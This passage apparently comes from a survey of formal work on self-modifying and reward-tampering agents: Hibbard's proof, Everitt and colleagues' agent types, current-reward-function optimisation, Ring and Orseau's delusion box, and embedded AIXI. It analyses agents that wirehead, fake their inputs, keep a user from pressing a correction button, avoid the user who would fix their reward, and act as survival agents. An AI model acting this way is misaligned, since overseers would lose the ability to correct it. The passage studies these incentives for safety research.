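- Agent 3 judges the whole future by the function it will have at the end.

Suppose the cleaning robot can rewrite its scoring function during the first of ten steps while still cleaning. From the second step on, it stands still and the new function scores every step 1.

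| Agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of rewriting it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 8 | 8, because it expects to go on cleaning | Indifferent |
| Agent 2 | 8 | 0.8 + 9 × 1 = 9.8 | Rewrites |
| Agent 3 | 8 | 10 | Rewrites |

Agent 2 can refuse the change if making it would lose too much score under its present function. If rewriting the function took the whole first step and left the floor dirty, it would score the same as taping the lens. Agent 2 would then accept the change only if more than five steps remained.

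Heinisch also considers an agent that will become a simpleton at the next step whatever it does. Agent 1 carries on as before, so the robot might charge its battery for cleaning it will never do. Heinisch calls Agent 1 dynamically inconsistent, because it prepares for opportunities that it predictably won't take. Agent 2 cares only about the current step. Agent 3 has no reason to prefer any action, because its final function scores them all equally.

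Heinisch rejected Agent 3 because it would wirehead whenever it could, and at first favoured Agent 2. In the comments, a reader objected that Agent 2 would steer towards scoring functions that are easy to satisfy. Heinisch agreed that it would probably do this, depending on how many steps were left and how much it would lose under its present function.

The comments also supplied a better design, which judges the future by its present function but predicts that its later self will act on a different one. A two-step game shows the difference. The agent chooses A or B twice, and its function changes between the two choices:

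| Choices | Utility under the original function | Utility under the new function |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

Agent 1 starts with A because it expects to choose A again and get 10. But its new function makes it choose B, which is worth −1 under the original function. An agent that foresees this starts with B, because its later self will then choose B again, giving a utility of 1.

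The commenter called this design Agent 4 and described it as a set of agents, one for each utility function, that play a game with each other. It refuses the gambit because rewriting scores only 0.8 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.7 under the cleaning robot's present utility function. Heinisch first thought Agent 4 was the same as Agent 2, then corrected Agent 4's formula so that each later action depends on the inputs up to that point. Heinisch liked the result but said it was no longer really AIXI.

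### Hibbard's proof

Earlier in 2012, Hibbard had proved that an agent that plans in this way will not change its utility function. In the proof, a self-modifying policy π takes a history h and returns an action a and the policy π′ to use at the next step. Its value is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ Σ(x) P(x | ha) v(π′, hax)

The function u stays the same throughout, even if the policy changes. The agent's own policy, π\*, always picks the action and next policy with the highest expected value. The proof assumes that π\* makes a mistake and derives a contradiction:

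1. Suppose that after some history h, π\* takes action a and switches to a different policy π′. The agent switches only for a strict improvement, so after action a, π′ must have a higher expected value than π\*.
2. Both expected values are averages over the next input, with the same probabilities. For at least one input x, π′ must therefore have a higher value than π\* after the history hax.
3. The two values at that point include the same utility u(hax) and the same discount factor. The action and next policy that π′ picks there must therefore be better than the pair that π\* picks.
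4. This is impossible, because π\* always picks the best pair.

The proof assumes that the discount factor is constant. An agent whose weighting of future steps changes over time can disagree with its later self, and may want to restrict what that later self can do. The proof also assumes that the environment can't read or change the agent's program, which excludes a programmer who edits it. Finally, it assumes that the agent switches policies only when the new one is strictly better. Otherwise, the agent could switch whenever two policies were tied.

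Hibbard adds that the agent can still improve its predictions. It learns how to predict by looking back at its history, so it doesn't have to rely on its old method's predictions to judge a new method.

### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved separate theorems for three kinds of agent in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). In their model, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of its policy or utility function for the next step. They deliberately exaggerated the agent's power by letting it make any change at any time. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification, because a Q-learner follows the same rule for mapping histories to actions even as its estimates change.

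| Type of agent | Function that judges the future | Policy it expects to follow later | Closest of the agents above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Later functions | Either version is possible | Agent 2 |
| Ignorant | Present function | Present policy | Agent 1 |
| Realistic | Present function | Whatever policy it will then have | Agent 4 |

A hedonistic agent does best to adopt a utility function that always returns 1. The agent's value is then 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible, whatever it does in the world. For example, a chess-playing agent might find a bug in its text interface that lets it submit a command to replace its utility function. After that, it would only need to stop anyone from changing the function back. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent might care only about survival, though it might instead be indifferent to being switched off.

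An ignorant agent assigns the same value to two policies that differ only in how they modify the agent. It is therefore indifferent to rewriting itself and may do so by accident. Such a robot might damage its own circuits because it expects to keep acting normally afterwards.

The theorem about realistic agents is more reassuring. If the agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally according to the original utility function. The model gives every possible input a positive probability, so switching to a policy that would act worse after even one of them would lower the agent's expected utility. An optimal agent therefore won't switch, and the same reasoning applies at each later step.

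This result improves on Hibbard's because it covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as replacing its code with a faster version. It may also adopt a policy that would act badly after histories that can't occur. The designer doesn't have to add a penalty for self-modification to the utility function.

However, the theorem guarantees only that the agent will preserve its scoring function. A realistic robot that counts camera readings of 1 will refuse to replace that count with a constant score, because with a constant score it would stand still and see fewer 1s. It will still tape its lens, which scores 9 under the original function.

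An agent's incentive to preserve its utility function can also interfere with learning. If a designer builds a value learner by replacing its utility function whenever new evidence arrives, a realistic agent will have reason to stop the replacements. Dewey's value learner avoids this problem because it always uses the same function of the history. A realistic agent may also remove a method of exploration, such as Thompson sampling, if exploring lowers its expected utility.

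### Current-reward-function optimisation

In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues apply the same idea to agents with a reward function that can change. An ordinary agent tries to maximise whatever its later reward functions will output. Under current-reward-function optimisation, the agent at step k predicts future states and scores them all with the function it has now:

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ)

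Sₜ is the state at step t, and Θₖ specifies the reward function at step k. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved the change is an improvement.

If the reward function changes, the agent may undo its own work. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, it might push rocks into the goal area and later remove them to make room for diamonds. The TI-considering agent (TI stands for time-inconsistency), which is the same as the realistic agent, takes such changes into account when it plans. The TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will follow its present reward function to the end, much as an ignorant agent does.

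The two versions respond differently to correction. Suppose the cleaning robot's owner wants quiet and will press a button after the first step to make the robot stand still for the other nine. Under the robot's present function, this leaves 1.7 clean steps instead of 8. A TI-considering robot would sacrifice up to 6.3 clean steps to keep its owner away from the button. A TI-ignoring robot calculates 8 whether or not the owner presses the button, so it would not sacrifice any to prevent this.

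The result in the grid is the same when a user can correct the agent's mistaken reward for rocks. The TI-considering agent avoids the user and gathers rocks. The TI-ignoring agent doesn't try to avoid the user, so the user corrects its reward and it gathers diamonds.

But a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to seek correction either, or to protect its reward function from damage. It wouldn't make a detour to meet the user. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether protecting the function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. They suggest that Q-learning may naturally be TI-ignoring, since it assumes the agent will take the best action at the next step. Some variants of SARSA, a related algorithm that learns from the action the agent actually takes next, may be TI-considering.

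These conclusions require that the reward function doesn't affect the world directly and that rewards depend only on the state. For example, if other agents can read the function, an agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. For the TI-considering version, the reward function must also carry no useful information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might change the function to learn something from the user's reaction.

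### When a reward-seeker becomes a survival agent

A reward-seeker that keeps its reward function can still falsify its inputs. Ring and Orseau studied an agent with a delusion box in an environment that can also read and change the agent's program. The agent plans realistically, and each of its actions has three parts: a program for the box, an ordinary action and the agent's own next program.

They compare the reward-seeker with a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step if its program is still the original and 0 otherwise. Under certain conditions, they argue, the two have the same optimal behaviour:

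1. With its original program, the reward-seeker sets the box to output a reward of 1 at every step.
2. The only other program it could have is a simpleton that sets the box to output 0.
3. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the program is intact, so the two agents have the same utility. They also look equally far ahead, so the same plans are best for both.

This is a very special case because the agent must already know its environment, and the box must be able to replace the reward without hiding other information, so that the agent can still watch for threats. The restriction to two programs matters most, because if a programmer installed a faster program that also kept the reward at 1, the reward-seeker would lose nothing, while the survival agent would lose all its later utility. Ring and Orseau still expect real reward-seekers to behave like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances".

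The conflict between using the box and staying safe is greater for agents that have to replace their observations. A goal-seeker might first make itself safe, for example by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. A prediction-seeker needs information about the world to survive, but gathering it leads to prediction errors. A knowledge-seeker also tries to preserve its program, but it isn't equivalent to a survival agent because staying intact doesn't guarantee that it will learn anything.

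Survival agents can also stop exploring. Suppose the environment deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action, then restores it. The agent will eventually stop taking that action, so it will never find out if the action later becomes harmless.

### Universal agents inside their environment

The theorems about realistic agents assume that the agent knows how each action will change its program. AIXI cannot represent such a change. Its formula assumes that AIXI itself will choose every later action, so AIXI plans like an ignorant agent. It can treat semimeasure loss as death, but this represents only the end of its inputs and rewards, not a change in how it chooses actions.

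Connecting such an agent to its own code doesn't solve the problem. *Failures of an embodied AIXI* considers doing this with AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, and observes that the result would no longer be AIXItl. A commenter expects the resulting agent to perform very poorly because it would start without a good model of self-modification, and so would almost certainly replace itself with something useless. The commenter says any agent without detailed initial knowledge of its environment has this problem.

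Other agents cause a further difficulty. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities a program can approach from below, and that AIXI itself is too complex to be part of any of them. If two AIXI agents shared a house, each would be part of the other's environment, so neither agent's hypotheses would include the true environment. Guarantees that require the true environment to be among the hypotheses would no longer apply.

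In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) proposed a measure of intelligence for agents that are part of their environment. The environment computes the agent, can modify it, and limits its computation time and space. Legg and Hutter's measure instead scores a policy that the environment cannot change.

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to state AIXI's commonly claimed failures precisely and prove that they occur. They focus on a variant called Joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI predicts its inputs and treats its actions as free choices, whereas Joint AIXI's prior covers both, so a single program can generate them together, much as the physical world produces both a robot's movements and what its camera sees. Their results suggest that this change to the prior isn't enough to make AIXI a good model of an agent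 inside its environment.
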